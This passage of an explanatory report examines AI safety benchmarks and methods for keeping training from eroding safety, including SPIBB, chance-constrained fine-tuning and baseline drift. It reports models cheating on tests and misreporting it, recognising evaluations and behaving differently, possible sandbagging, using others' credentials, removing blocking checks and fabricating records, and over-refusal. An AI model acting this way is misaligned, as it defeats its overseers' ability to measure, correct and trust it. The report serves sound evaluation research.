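| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.0% | 42.5% | 43.8% |
| Grok 4.20 | 56.4% | 69.2% | 62.8% |

Claude Opus 4.7 committed no violations, but the test had so few tasks that this result is still statistically compatible with violations in up to 8.8% of tasks of this kind. Eight of the twelve models broke the rules more often in the mandated version, and three broke them less often. The researchers also found many cases in which a model later judged its own actions to be unethical.

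The two versions share the same files, tools and rules, so the difference in their violation rates measures the effect of the wording. For gpt-oss-120b, a direct order to reach the number raised the violation rate by 17.5 percentage points. But both versions include the indicator, so the benchmark can't show how often the agents would break the rules without a target. In the clinical trial task, the quota is the only apparent reason to change the records, but the cause is less clear in tasks where carelessness could lead to the same action.

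The benchmark's comparison of new models with their predecessors gave mixed results. It is even weaker evidence of causation, because the new models differed from the old ones in data, size and training method as well as in what their developers maximised. According to the paper, the benchmark can compare versions but cannot support causal claims about training.

### How often agents cheat on tests

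An agent can raise its score on many capability tests by cheating. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* describes an unreleased OpenAI agent that had to list lakes above a certain size and cite a web page. It found the right lakes but couldn't supply the citation, so it uploaded its own answer to the internet and cited that.

Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, in December 2026. The tracker measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, and the company has tested 20 models. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. iAfrica reports figures from the same tracker of 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

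These rates depend heavily on the test. On CheatBench, a benchmark from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, the cheating rates were 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for the next-best model and 78% for Grok, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026).

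IT Brew links such behaviour to reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which rewards whatever produces the right result. This hypothesis is reasonable, but the benchmarks can't test it because they compare finished models. The range of Gray Swan's results shows that a model can be very capable without cheating often.

Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter hopes that the tracker will start a "race to the top", iAfrica reports. Such a race would turn the cheating rate into a target. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. This makes it harder to train for the particular test, but developers could still choose whichever version of a model happens to do best on it. Gray Swan (2026) says that it pays for the public evaluations itself, although it also does private evaluations for AI companies.

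Cheating also makes measurements of capability hard to interpret. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task (in the time a person would need) that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it gave GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's newest model at the time, more than 100 programming tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports the results of three ways of scoring:

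- If METR counted runs with cheating as failures, its usual practice, the time horizon was about 11.3 hours.
- If it counted them as successes, the time horizon was over 270 hours.
- If it discarded them, it lost data from some of its most informative tasks, and the estimate became too uncertain to use.

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. A developer that chose models by time horizon and counted cheating as success would select for cheating. The figures show how much a score can depend on the scoring rule, but not why GPT-5.6 Sol cheated.

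OpenAI's own tests found similar behaviour outside METR's tasks. OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol repeat real programming work from its employees, and in about one task in 400 the model did something a reasonable user would strongly object to. This was far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5. OpenAI attributed the behaviour to the model being overeager to finish the task and reading instructions too permissively. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports OpenAI's account that models in the July 2026 Hugging Face incident became focused on solving a cybersecurity evaluation. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly motivated by understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked.

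### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that researchers are testing it, which may change how it behaves. Researchers often measure it by counting the times a model mentions a test in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. This count can be too low, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. According to Business Standard, Anthropic accepts in its 2026 Risk Report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

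The training against covert actions also made o3 and o4-mini mention tests more often. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* reports an increase from 2.3% to 4.5% for o3 and from 0.9% to 5.5% for o4-mini. The Decoder reports that covert actions became more common when the researchers removed signs of test awareness from the models' reasoning, and less common when they added them. This is causal evidence that test awareness affected behaviour, because the researchers altered the awareness itself.

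Some of the apparent improvement in safety was therefore probably an improvement in recognising tests. If both rates come from the same runs, o3 mentioned a test in only 4.5% of them after training, so stated awareness can explain at most 4.5 points of the 12.6-point fall in covert actions. Unstated awareness could explain more, but these figures don't measure it.

Training for capability can also increase this kind of reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that, over part of a training run focused on capabilities, models reasoned more and more about how their environment rewarded, graded or supervised them. The increase appeared in safety tests, capability tests and games. They call such reasoning "metagaming", a broader concept than evaluation awareness because a model can think about oversight when nobody is testing it. They consider metagaming harmless in itself,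 but a model would need it to get around monitoring. The study followed one training run and had no comparison run with a different reward, so it links metagaming to this training but doesn't show which part of the training produced it.

Newer models seem to recognise tests more often. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the model showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

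### How selection by test scores can go wrong

Developers who pick the model with the best safety score may favour models that recognise tests, even if nobody trains a model to do so. Suppose model A misbehaves in 5% of cases, whether or not researchers are testing it. Model B misbehaves in 10% of cases in ordinary use, but it recognises 80% of tests and always behaves well when it does. On the test, B misbehaves in only 2% of cases. A developer who minimises the measured rate picks B, which misbehaves twice as often as A in ordinary use. A floor set at A's score doesn't solve this problem, since B would pass it.

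The example assumes that models behave better when they recognise a test. The experiments on o3 and o4-mini support this assumption, but OpenAI later found the opposite pattern. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, a post from December 2026, summarises a study that compared how well models respected warnings in a safety test and in real use, using anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), all six models did worse on the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. They mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

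The researchers' explanation is that the models often misjudged what the test was for. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in its material, it succeeded only 22.8% of the time, presumably because it treated the genuine warning as an attack. The study doesn't establish that the wrong guesses caused the failures, because the researchers sorted these runs by what the models had guessed, and a confusing case could produce both a wrong guess and a wrong action. The test cases also matched real cases only approximately.

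In the OpenAI study, models with higher test scores still tended to behave better in real use. This supports choosing models by the test, since the choice depends on their ranking and not on the scores themselves. But six models give only a rough idea of how reliable the ranking is. The gap between test and real use also varied by 27 points from one model to another, so a model could score below its predecessor on the test while behaving better in use, or the reverse.

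OpenAI also reports a success from raising safety scores. It built tests from failures seen in real use, and found that improving its model on those tests led to safer behaviour after release. It also made other changes, including training the model to remember instructions over long tasks and adding a monitor that could pause a session, so the report is not clear evidence that raising the test scores was enough. Still, a test based on real failures is probably a better proxy than one based on invented scenarios.

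Evaluation awareness creates a different risk in tests for dangerous capabilities, where a low score looks reassuring. Anthropic's Risk Report says that a model could deliberately underperform ("sandbagging") to improve its chances of release or to reduce the monitoring it faces. The report does not claim that a model has done this for those reasons.

One response is to make tests less predictable. OpenAI gives other AI agents large amounts of computing power to search for misbehaviour, changing the task after each attempt. These auditors have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. Because the auditors look for the worst cases, their findings show that models can behave this way but don't measure how often they do.

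### Safety scores that reward refusing everything

Even a safety test that no model recognises as a test can distort behaviour if it measures only part of what people want. The simplest safety score for a language model is the share of harmful requests that it refuses. A model can get a perfect score by refusing every request, but it would then also refuse harmless ones, which is called over-refusal. Cheating rates have the same weakness. Under Gray Swan's definition, an agent that immediately gave up on every task would have a cheating rate of 0%.

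Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a Safety Index designed to avoid this. It gives models harmful and harmless requests about the same kinds of harm, such as cyberattacks or self-harm, and measures how often they refuse the harmful ones and answer the harmless ones. The index averages the two rates, with more weight on refusals. It covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, and leaves out areas such as bias where the right answer is a matter of judgement.

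A model that refuses everything maximises a refusal score by definition. An index of finished models can't show how far real training moves models in that direction. Developers do treat over-refusal as a real risk. When OpenAI and Apollo Research trained o3 and o4-mini against covert actions, they included examples specifically to keep the models from rejecting normal requests.

Scoring a model both on refusing harmful requests and on answering harmless ones removes the reward for refusing everything. If refusing harmful requests had two-thirds of the weight, a model that refused every request would score 67, while one that handled 95% of each kind correctly would score 95. But the combined score, like any weighted sum, can rise while safety falls. Suppose a new version of a model answers 95% of harmless requests instead of 75%, but refuses 90% of harmful ones instead of 98%. With the same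 weights, its score rises from 90.3 to 91.7, although it complies with five times as many harmful requests.

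## How can training be made to keep what a model already does safely?

A developer can test each new model and reject it if safety has fallen, but by then the developer has paid for the training and still has only the old model to offer. Several methods instead apply the safety requirement during training. Some hold fixed a system's choices in unfamiliar situations, some hold fixed its replies to a list of safety prompts, and others limit the range in which its parameters may move.

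### Safe policy improvement

Safe policy improvement comes from reinforcement learning on recorded data. For example, a hospital may have records of the treatments given under its current policy and how the patients fared, and want a better policy without experimenting on anyone. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, point to crop management and clinical tests, where a decision's results may take years to appear and a bad update could stay in use all that time.

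Let ρ(π) be the expected total reward of a policy π in the real environment, and let π_b be the old policy, which serves as the baseline. The guarantee is

P[ ρ(π) ≥ ρ(π_b) − ζ ] ≥ 1 − δ

If ζ is 2 and δ is 0.05, the developer can be 95% confident that the new policy earns at most 2 points less than the old one. The remaining 5% is the chance that the records were misleading about the environment.

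The usual way to learn from records is to build a model of the environment from the observed frequencies and average rewards, then find the policy that does best in that model. This maximises an estimate, so it is subject to regressional Goodhart. An action that the old policy tried only a few times, with lucky results, looks better than it is. Plenty of data on every action in every situation would solve the problem, but *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* notes that even in very small tasks the least-tried action almost always has no examples.

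The method of Laroche and colleagues, called SPIBB, changes the old policy only where the records contain enough evidence. It has five steps:

1. Count how often the old policy took each action in each state (each situation the system can be in).
2. Mark every pair of state and action with fewer than N examples as uncertain.
3. For each uncertain pair, copy the probability that the old policy gave to the action.
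4. In each state, give all the remaining probability to the well-tested action with the highest estimated value.
5. Recalculate the estimated values under the new policy, and repeat step 4 until the policy stops changing.

Suppose a help-desk system can respond to a certain complaint in four ways and earns a reward of 1 if it solves the customer's problem. The records contain 1,000 such complaints, and N is 100.

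| Response | Old policy | Times tried | Success rate | Policy that trusts the records | SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send instructions | 50% | 500 | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Ask a question | 30% | 300 | 70% | 0% | 99% |
| Link to the manual | 19% | 190 | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Restart the service | 1% | 10 | 80% | 100% | 1% |

Restarting worked in eight cases out of ten, which could easily be luck. If it really works half the time and the other three rates are accurate, the policy based only on the recorded rates solves 50% of complaints, fewer than the old policy's 59.1%. SPIBB solves 69.8%. Its gain of 10.7 points over the old policy doesn't depend on how well restarting works, because both policies restart the service equally often.

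This also explains why copying helps when a task has many steps. A formula that Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, use in their proofs gives the difference in value between the two policies:

V(π) − V(π_b) = Σ_s d(s) Σ_a [π(a | s) − π_b(a | s)] · Q(s, a)

Here d(s) is how often the new policy visits state s, with later visits counting for less, and Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then following the old policy. An uncertain action has the same probability under both policies, so its term drops out of the sum. The developer must still estimate Q for the well-tested actions, which depends partly on what happens in later states.

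Laroche and colleagues also tried a looser rule, under which the new policy may take an uncertain action less often than the old policy but never more often. Their proof doesn't cover this version, but in their experiments it was even safer than the original and earned more reward in most cases.

### How much data the guarantee needs

For SPIBB, the margin in the guarantee is

ζ = (4 · V_max / (1 − γ)) · √( (2/N) · log( 2 · |X| · |A| · 2^|X| / δ ) ) − estimated gain

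V_max is a limit on the size of the total reward, |X| is the number of states, and |A| is the number of actions. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The estimated gain is how much better the new policy does than the old one in the model built from the records. Halving the first term requires four times as many examples of each action.

Scholl and colleagues calculated what this means for a small game in which a boat on a river earns more the closer it gets to a waterfall, but returns to the start if it goes over. The boat has 25 possible positions and five actions. A random policy earns 20.7 points, the baseline earns 29.5 and the best possible policy earns 43.1. For 95% confidence that the new policy is at most 8 points worse than the baseline, leaving any estimated gain aside, the formula requires about two million examples of an action in a position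 before SPIBB may change how often the policy takes that action there. Even then, the new policy would be guaranteed only 21.5 points, barely more than the random policy earns.

Scholl and colleagues left SPIBB out of their test of the guarantees because, with any reasonable amount of data, it would have returned the old policy. When they chose N for good performance instead, they set it to 7. The formula then gives a margin of more than 4,000 points, although total rewards in the game range only from 0 to 80. SPIBB still did far better in its worst runs than ordinary learning from the records. The practical case for SPIBB therefore rests on experiments like this one, because the guarantee rules out nothing at the settings researchers use.

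SPIBB also needs to know the probabilities in the old policy, which nobody may have written down if, for example, the decisions were made by doctors. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* shows that a developer can estimate them from how often each action appears in the records. The margin then grows by

(2 · R_max / (1 − γ)) · √( (3 · |X| · |A| + 4 · log(1/δ′)) / (2n) )

where R_max is the largest reward for a single step, n is the number of recorded episodes, and the chance of failure rises by 2δ′. Developers of language models can avoid this cost by keeping a copy of the reference model.

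### A hard problem and a mistaken proof

Copying the old policy wherever data are scarce is a crude rule. An ideal method would consider every environment M that is consistent with the records and find the policy with the largest guaranteed improvement:

maximise over π the minimum over M of [ρ(π, M) − ρ(π_b, M)]

*Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (2016) proposed this test, which compares both policies in the same environment. A more common test requires the new policy's worst case to beat the old policy's best case. That test is so strict that when data are scarce, the old policy may fail even when compared with itself.

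The ideal policy may have to choose at random. Suppose the records are consistent with two environments. One change to the old policy gains a point in the first environment and nothing in the second, and another change does the reverse. Neither change guarantees an improvement, but a policy that picks between them with equal probability gains half a point on average in either environment.

However, the paper proves that finding the ideal policy is NP-hard, so no known method solves every such problem in polynomial time. Even working out the worst case for one given policy is NP-hard. The problem becomes tractable if the developer knows exactly how the environment responds to the old policy's actions, and the paper's approximate algorithm assumes this knowledge. Laroche and colleagues object that if the old policy tries every action at least some of the time, this assumption amounts to trusting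 the records completely.

SPIBB avoids the hard problem by searching a smaller set of policies. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, tried to enlarge that set. Their method, Soft-SPIBB, replaces the all-or-nothing threshold with an error budget for each state:

Σ_a e(s, a) · |π(a | s) − π_b(a | s)| ≤ ε

The error e(s, a) shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. In the help-desk example, restarting the service has 10 examples and asking a question has 300, so the error for restarting is about 5.5 times as large. Adding a percentage point to the probability of restarting therefore uses about 5.5 times as much of the budget as adding one to the probability of asking.

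Nadjahi and colleagues called the method provably safe, but in 2022 Scholl and colleagues showed that the proof relied on an assumption that often fails. The assumption limits how fast uncertainty grows from one step to the next. On average, the error at the next step may be at most κ times the present error, where κ is less than 1/γ. If an action leads to one of n end states with equal probability, the recorded examples are divided among those states, so the average error there is at least √n times the present error. With two end states this factor is about 1.41, so the assumption fails whenever γ is above about 0.71. The experiments used a γ of 0.95. Scholl and colleagues also checked a standard set of randomly generated problems, and for γ above 0.6 they found no combination of baseline and dataset for which the assumption held throughout.

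Nadjahi and colleagues proved a second theorem that doesn't need this assumption, but it applies only to policies that look at least as good as the old one in every state. Soft-SPIBB does not ensure this when it runs for several rounds. Scholl and colleagues added this condition to the algorithm, changed how it estimates values, and proved that the resulting algorithm is safe.

They then tested the corrected method on the river game with a guaranteed minimum of 21.5 points. With 5,000 recorded steps, the worst 1% of runs averaged 29.6 points, almost the same as the baseline. With a million steps they averaged 32.1, or 35.4 with a tighter formula for the error. None of the 10,000 runs fell below the guaranteed minimum, which suggests that the guarantee is still too loose. In the experiments tuned for performance, the original Soft-SPIBB did slightly better than the corrected version, and another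 variant without a proof did best in the family. The mistake in the proof therefore removed a reason to trust Soft-SPIBB but did not show that it was dangerous.

### Floors for single examples in language models

SPIBB's counts don't work for language models, because the state is all the text so far and few long texts occur twice. Nearly every count would be zero, so SPIBB would almost always copy the old model. Laroche and colleagues built a neural-network version that estimates counts, but Scholl and colleagues note that research on continuous environments, where exact counting is also impossible, has so far offered no safety guarantees. Methods for language models instead compare the old and new models on a list of examples.

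FlipGuard (Zhu et al., 2024) is an early method of this kind, designed to prevent regressions during training on human preferences. It finds examples on which the model being trained gets a lower reward score than the reference model, and applies a constraint that pulls the model's behaviour back towards the reference model on those examples. Unlike the KL penalty, it does not constrain the model on examples where it has improved, but it misses regressions that do not lower the reward score.

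The limit that Entesari and Fazlyab proposed in September 2026, on the share of safety examples that may regress, needs no reward score. For each safety prompt xᵢ with a desired reply yᵢ, they define the drop as

Δᵢ = log π_ref(yᵢ | xᵢ) − log π(yᵢ | xᵢ)

A drop of 0.1 means that the model is about 10% less likely to give the reply than the reference model was. After a drop of 1.5, it is less than a quarter as likely to do so. The drop covers the whole reply, so for a reply of 100 tokens a limit of 0.1 allows an average of only 0.001 per token. The constraint is

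(number of examples with Δᵢ > τ) / n ≤ α

where τ is the largest acceptable drop and α is the largest share of the n examples that may exceed it.

A limit on the average drop would miss some serious regressions. If 60 prompts out of 1,000 drop by 1.5 and the rest don't change, the average drop is 0.09, which is within a limit of 0.1, but 6% of the prompts have regressed, which exceeds a limit of 5%. Improvements on other prompts can hide even larger regressions. If 100 prompts drop by 3 and the other 900 improve by 0.25, the average drop is only 0.075, although the safe reply has become about 20 times less likely on a tenth of the prompts. This is a particular risk in training, because an average limit allows the entire drop to be concentrated on the few safety prompts that conflict most with the new task.

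### How the gradient correction works

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's parameters in small steps, each in the direction that most reduces its error on the new task. The share of regressed examples is hard to control in this way, because it jumps when an example crosses τ and otherwise stays the same, so it gives no direction in which to move. Entesari and Fazlyab replace the count with a ramp, which scores each example as

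max(0, 1 + β(Δᵢ − τ))

An example that has dropped by more than τ has a ramp score of more than 1. So if the average ramp score is at most α, the share of regressed examples is also at most α.

In their main experiments, τ is 0.1, β is 10 and α is 0.05. The ramp then simplifies to 10 · max(0, Δᵢ), and the condition becomes

average of max(0, Δᵢ) ≤ 0.005

So the training does enforce an average, but a very strict one, in which improvements can't offset regressions. In the example with 60 regressed prompts, the average is 0.09, or 18 times the limit of 0.005. The ramp is stricter than the rule it replaces. A drop of 0.2 on 4% of examples would pass the 5% limit but fail the ramp, because the average is 0.008. The ramp also limits the size of regressions, which the share rule does not. If 1% of examples regress, they can drop by at most 0.5 on average.

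At each training step, the method works out the ordinary fine-tuning step and checks whether it would use up too much of the remaining room. Let g be the average ramp score minus α, so that g is zero at the limit and negative when there is room left. A step d is acceptable if

∇g · d ≤ −κg

where ∇g is the direction in which g rises fastest and κ sets how much of the remaining room a step may use. If the ordinary step satisfies this condition, the method leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, it subtracts the smallest multiple of ∇g that makes the step acceptable.

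For example, suppose a model has two parameters, the ordinary step is (2, 1), and only the second parameter affects safety, so ∇g is (0, 1). Let κ be 10.

| State of the constraint | g | Largest allowed ∇g · d | Corrected step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No example has regressed | −0.05 | 0.5 | (2, 0.5) |
| At the limit | 0 | 0 | (2, 0) |
| Limit broken | 0.05 | −0.5 | (2, −0.5) |

The model always keeps all its progress along the first parameter. Once it has broken the limit, the correction reverses its movement along the second parameter to repair the damage.

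In exact form, this procedure would keep a model within the limit throughout training. In practice, the method estimates g and ∇g from ten safety examples at each step, so sampling errors can push the model over the limit. Entesari and Fazlyab suggest adding a buffer to allow for these errors. The method's extra calculation roughly doubles the time each step takes.

### What happened when half the training data was harmful

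Entesari and Fazlyab tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B and the 4-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 3.5. They first trained each model on 5,000 safe replies from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, and used the result as the reference model. They then fine-tuned it on one of three tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews, sorting news by topic or solving school mathematics problems. Half of the fine-tuning data consisted of harmful requests with harmful replies. Afterwards, they gave each model 700 new harmful prompts and used a separate classifier to judge its replies.

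Mathematics showed the conflict between safety and learning most clearly. The figures for the two fine-tuned versions are averages of three runs.

| Model | Harmful replies: reference | Harmful replies: ordinary fine-tuning | Harmful replies: with constraint | Maths accuracy: reference | Maths accuracy: ordinary fine-tuning | Maths accuracy: with constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 35.0% | 63.7% | 36.0% | 17.0% | 63.3% | 26.7% |
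| Qwen 3.5 9B | 54.6% | 68.1% | 54.8% | 25.0% | 30.0% | 32.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.6% | 89.4% | 79.4% | 17.5% | 35.5% | 26.8% |

The constraint kept the rate of harmful replies close to the reference model's, while ordinary fine-tuning raised it by 11 to 29 percentage points. With the constraint, the smaller Qwen model lost more than half of the accuracy that ordinary fine-tuning achieved. The loss was small on the film reviews, where the model scored 95.7% with the constraint and 97.3% without it.

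The result held fairly well when the researchers varied the share of harmful data. On film reviews, raising the share from 5% to 50% increased the smaller Qwen model's harmful replies from 31.1% to 34.0% with the constraint, and from 42.5% to 54.6% without it. In mathematics, however, the constrained model replied harmfully to 38.6% to 40.4% of prompts when the harmful share was between 5% and 25%, somewhat above the reference model's 35.0%.

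Preserving the reference model's behaviour did not make these models safe, since the Llama reference model gave harmful replies to 78.6% of the prompts. The first stage of training had raised the rate of harmful replies in two of the three models, from 55.3% to 78.6% for Llama and from 43.4% to 54.6% for the larger Qwen model, and the constraint preserved these higher rates.

Entesari and Fazlyab's results are more mixed than their conclusion that their method consistently outperforms earlier ones. With SafeLoRA, which corrects the changes to a model after fine-tuning, the larger Qwen model gave fewer harmful replies than with their method on all three tasks. Entesari and Fazlyab argue that methods with lower harm achieve it because they fail to learn the task. That explanation fits the mathematics results, where SafeLoRA reached 25.8% accuracy and their method 32.5%, but not the film reviews,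 where SafeLoRA was slightly better on both safety and accuracy. The differences on film reviews are within the variation between runs, however.

The experiments also don't show that limiting the share of regressions works better than limiting the average. None of the rival methods puts a hard limit on the average drop, and the ramp is a kind of average. When the researchers changed α from 1% to 20% in one setting, the rate of harmful replies stayed between 30.0% and 32.0% with no clear trend. They don't report how many safety examples dropped by more than 0.1, so the results don't directly show whether the limit held.

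In a further test, setting a floor on a proxy for safety did not preserve the safety of models that started out safer. The researchers used versions of the three models trained with a method called Antibody, then fine-tuned them on the film reviews with the constraint. The smaller Qwen model's rate of harmful replies rose from 20.4% to 37.8%, higher than the 34.0% reached from the less safe reference model. The rate also rose from 22.4% to 44.4% for the larger Qwen model and from 42.6% to 63.5% for Llama, though both ended lower than they had from the less safe reference models. Entesari and Fazlyab think that the likelihood of the listed replies doesn't capture all of the extra safety, and that the safer model may need a smaller τ.

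### Certifying a safe range for the parameters

Before new training begins, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (*Provably Safe Model Updates*, 2025) look for a region around the current model's parameters in which every model meets a requirement, such as an error rate of at most 10% on an earlier task. A developer can then train the model by any method on any data, and afterwards move its parameters to the nearest point inside the region.

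The simplest region gives each parameter its own interval. Suppose a parameter is now 0.80 and its certified interval runs from 0.70 to 0.95. If training moves it to 1.10, the developer sets it back to 0.95. To certify the intervals, the researchers calculate limits on the model's possible outputs when every parameter can take any value in its interval. An optimisation procedure then enlarges the region as far as it can without breaking the requirement.

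A region that contains only the current model is valid if that model meets the requirement, but it allows no learning. Finding the largest region is intractable, so the method uses simple shapes and cautious limits, which exclude some safe models. A large region may also be of little use if it extends in directions that don't help with the next task. The method therefore shapes the region using estimates of which parameters matter most for the current task, or a small amount of data from the next one. If a model must preserve several earlier tasks, its parameters have to stay where all the regions overlap, which can leave less room to learn with each new task.

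The requirement is an absolute threshold that the current model must already meet. A developer could make it relative by setting the threshold at the current model's error rate plus a margin. But the requirement applies to an average, so some answers can still get worse within the certified region.

This guarantee is stronger than Entesari and Fazlyab's in one respect, because it doesn't depend on how the later training works and would hold even if somebody chose the new data to do damage. The researchers tested their method on image recognition, hate speech classification and adapting a model to several languages, and it matched or beat established methods for preventing a model from forgetting earlier tasks. These tasks are far narrower than the behaviour of a general-purpose assistant, whose safety is much harder to express as a single error rate.

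### Keeping capability during safety training

Safety training can also damage abilities that developers want to keep. In Entesari and Fazlyab's experiments, the first stage of training on safe replies lowered the smaller Qwen model's accuracy in mathematics from 28.0% to 17.0%, and the larger model's from 38.0% to 25.0%. Some of the drop may come from a change in style rather than ability, because the test cut off answers after 256 tokens and required an exact match with the final result.

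*On-Policy Consistency Training*, from May 2026, addresses this reverse problem. In principle, a developer could also reverse the chance constraint, improving safety as far as possible while allowing at most a share α of capability examples to regress by more than τ. The choice of examples would matter just as much. A fixed list measures how likely the model is to produce someone else's answer, and that likelihood may fall simply because the model has learned another good way to say the same thing.

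On-policy methods avoid this by using answers the model writes during training. Entesari and Fazlyab suggest an on-policy version of their constraint, in which a reward model would score the model's replies to safety prompts. This would track the model's actual behavior more closely but bring back the risk that training exploits errors in the reward model.

### What each guarantee assumes about the data

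SPIBB's guarantee assumes that the records come from the environment where the new policy will work, and that this environment doesn't change. Within that environment, gaps in the data limit how much the new policy can improve but don't make it less safe. If the old policy always chose the same action in a given state, the records contain nothing about the alternatives, so SPIBB keeps the old choice. Scholl and colleagues had to make the baseline in their river game sometimes act at random so the records would cover other actions.

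Fine-tuning a language model has no such default. The same parameters affect the replies to every prompt, so training can change behaviour on prompts that aren't in any dataset. The chance constraint corrects only regressions on its safety examples. If those examples don't include requests for help with a cyberattack, for example, the model could become much more likely to help with one without triggering any correction, unless the change also affected the replies in those examples. Entesari and Fazlyab took their test prompts from the same dataset as their safety examples, so their results don't show how well the protection extends to other kinds of request.

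Even the prompts on the list are protected only as a group. Suppose 200 of the 5,000 safety examples concern biological weapons. All 200 could regress without exceeding the 5% limit, because they make up only 4% of the total. With the settings in the main experiments, the ramp would hold their average drop to 0.125, but a developer that considers these examples more important than the rest would need a separate limit for them.

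The certified region is valid only if the test data are a fair sample of the cases in which the requirement has to hold. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues calculate how far a finite sample might misrepresent those cases and allow for a small probability of failure. Their calculation covers an unlucky sample but not a change in how people use the model. If requests that were rare in the sample later become common, the average error can exceed the limit even if the parameters stay inside the region.

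## Which baseline should count, and what proves that a system has not fallen below it?

Safe policy improvement and safety-preserving fine-tuning compare one new system with one old one. A developer that keeps releasing models can choose among several old ones as the baseline, and that choice determines how far safety can fall over the years. The developer also needs a rule for interpreting test results, because a score from a few hundred prompts is only an estimate.

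### Four possible baselines

A developer could compare a new model with:

- the previous version, which the new model will replace
- a fixed early version, such as the first model the developer released
- the best version so far on the property in question
- the situation without the system, meaning what users and attackers could do if the developer released nothing

The first three can lead to different conclusions from the same test results. Suppose the margin is one point, the first model scores 90 for safety, and the developer then produces candidates that score 94, 93, 92, 91, 90, 89 and 88, in that order.

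| Baseline | Candidates rejected | Score of the model in use at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Previous version | None | 88 |
| First version | 88 | 89 |
| Best version so far | 92, 91, 90, 89 and 88 | 93 |

Only using the best version so far as the baseline protects the gain from 90 to 94. However, the highest of many noisy scores is probably too high. If ten versions are equally safe and each score has a standard error of one point, the best score will be about 1.5 points above the true value on average. An eleventh version that is just as safe would then fail a one-point margin about two-thirds of the time. The developer can reduce this problem by testing the best version again on new prompts and using the new score as the baseline.

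The situation without the system is the natural baseline for harm to other people. For example, a developer might ask how many more cyberattacks would succeed if attackers had the model. This baseline is hard to measure because nobody observes what would have happened without the release. If the baseline includes competitors' models, it also changes as they are released, so each company's release makes the next company's release look less harmful.

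### How small permitted falls add up

Comparing each version only with the one before it allows baseline drift. If each release may score one point lower than the last, a model's score can fall from 90 to 80 over ten releases, although every release passes. If the score is the percentage of prompts that the model handles safely, its failure rate has doubled from 10% to 20%. With a proportional margin of 5% per release, the score could fall from 90 to about 54 over the same ten releases.

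Medical researchers call the same problem biocreep. When an effective treatment exists, it may be unethical to give patients a placebo, so researchers run a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new treatment is worse than the existing one by more than a set margin. According to *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, American and European regulators want researchers to use the narrower of two limits as this margin. One limit typically preserves at least half of the existing treatment's effect, and the other is the smallest difference that matters to patients.

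Suppose drug A prevents four more days of migraine a month than a placebo. If the margin allows drug B to be up to two days worse than A, B could pass while preventing only two days. If researchers then test drug C against B with the same margin, C could pass while working no better than a placebo. *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine trials, recommends tying margins at least partly to the original placebo-controlled results. Drug C would then have to prevent at least two more days than a placebo, however weak B was.

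Medical devices are a closer parallel to AI models because manufacturers regularly release new generations. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of heart trials, warns that testing each generation of stents or artificial valves only against the last risks biocreep, in which small losses accumulate. Many of these trials allowed relative margins above 1.5. If that means each new device could cause up to 1.5 times as many bad outcomes as the one before, five successive replacements could lead to more than seven times as many as the original device.

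The review also objects to accepting a loss of effectiveness for an undemonstrated benefit. Its example is a dissolving scaffold, which doctors hoped would cause fewer late blood clots than ordinary stents and require a shorter course of medication. Trials found it non-inferior on early clotting, but later experience showed that such benefits may not appear or that the device may do worse than usual care. An AI developer that accepts a small fall in safety for greater usefulness should likewise measure the gain in usefulness.

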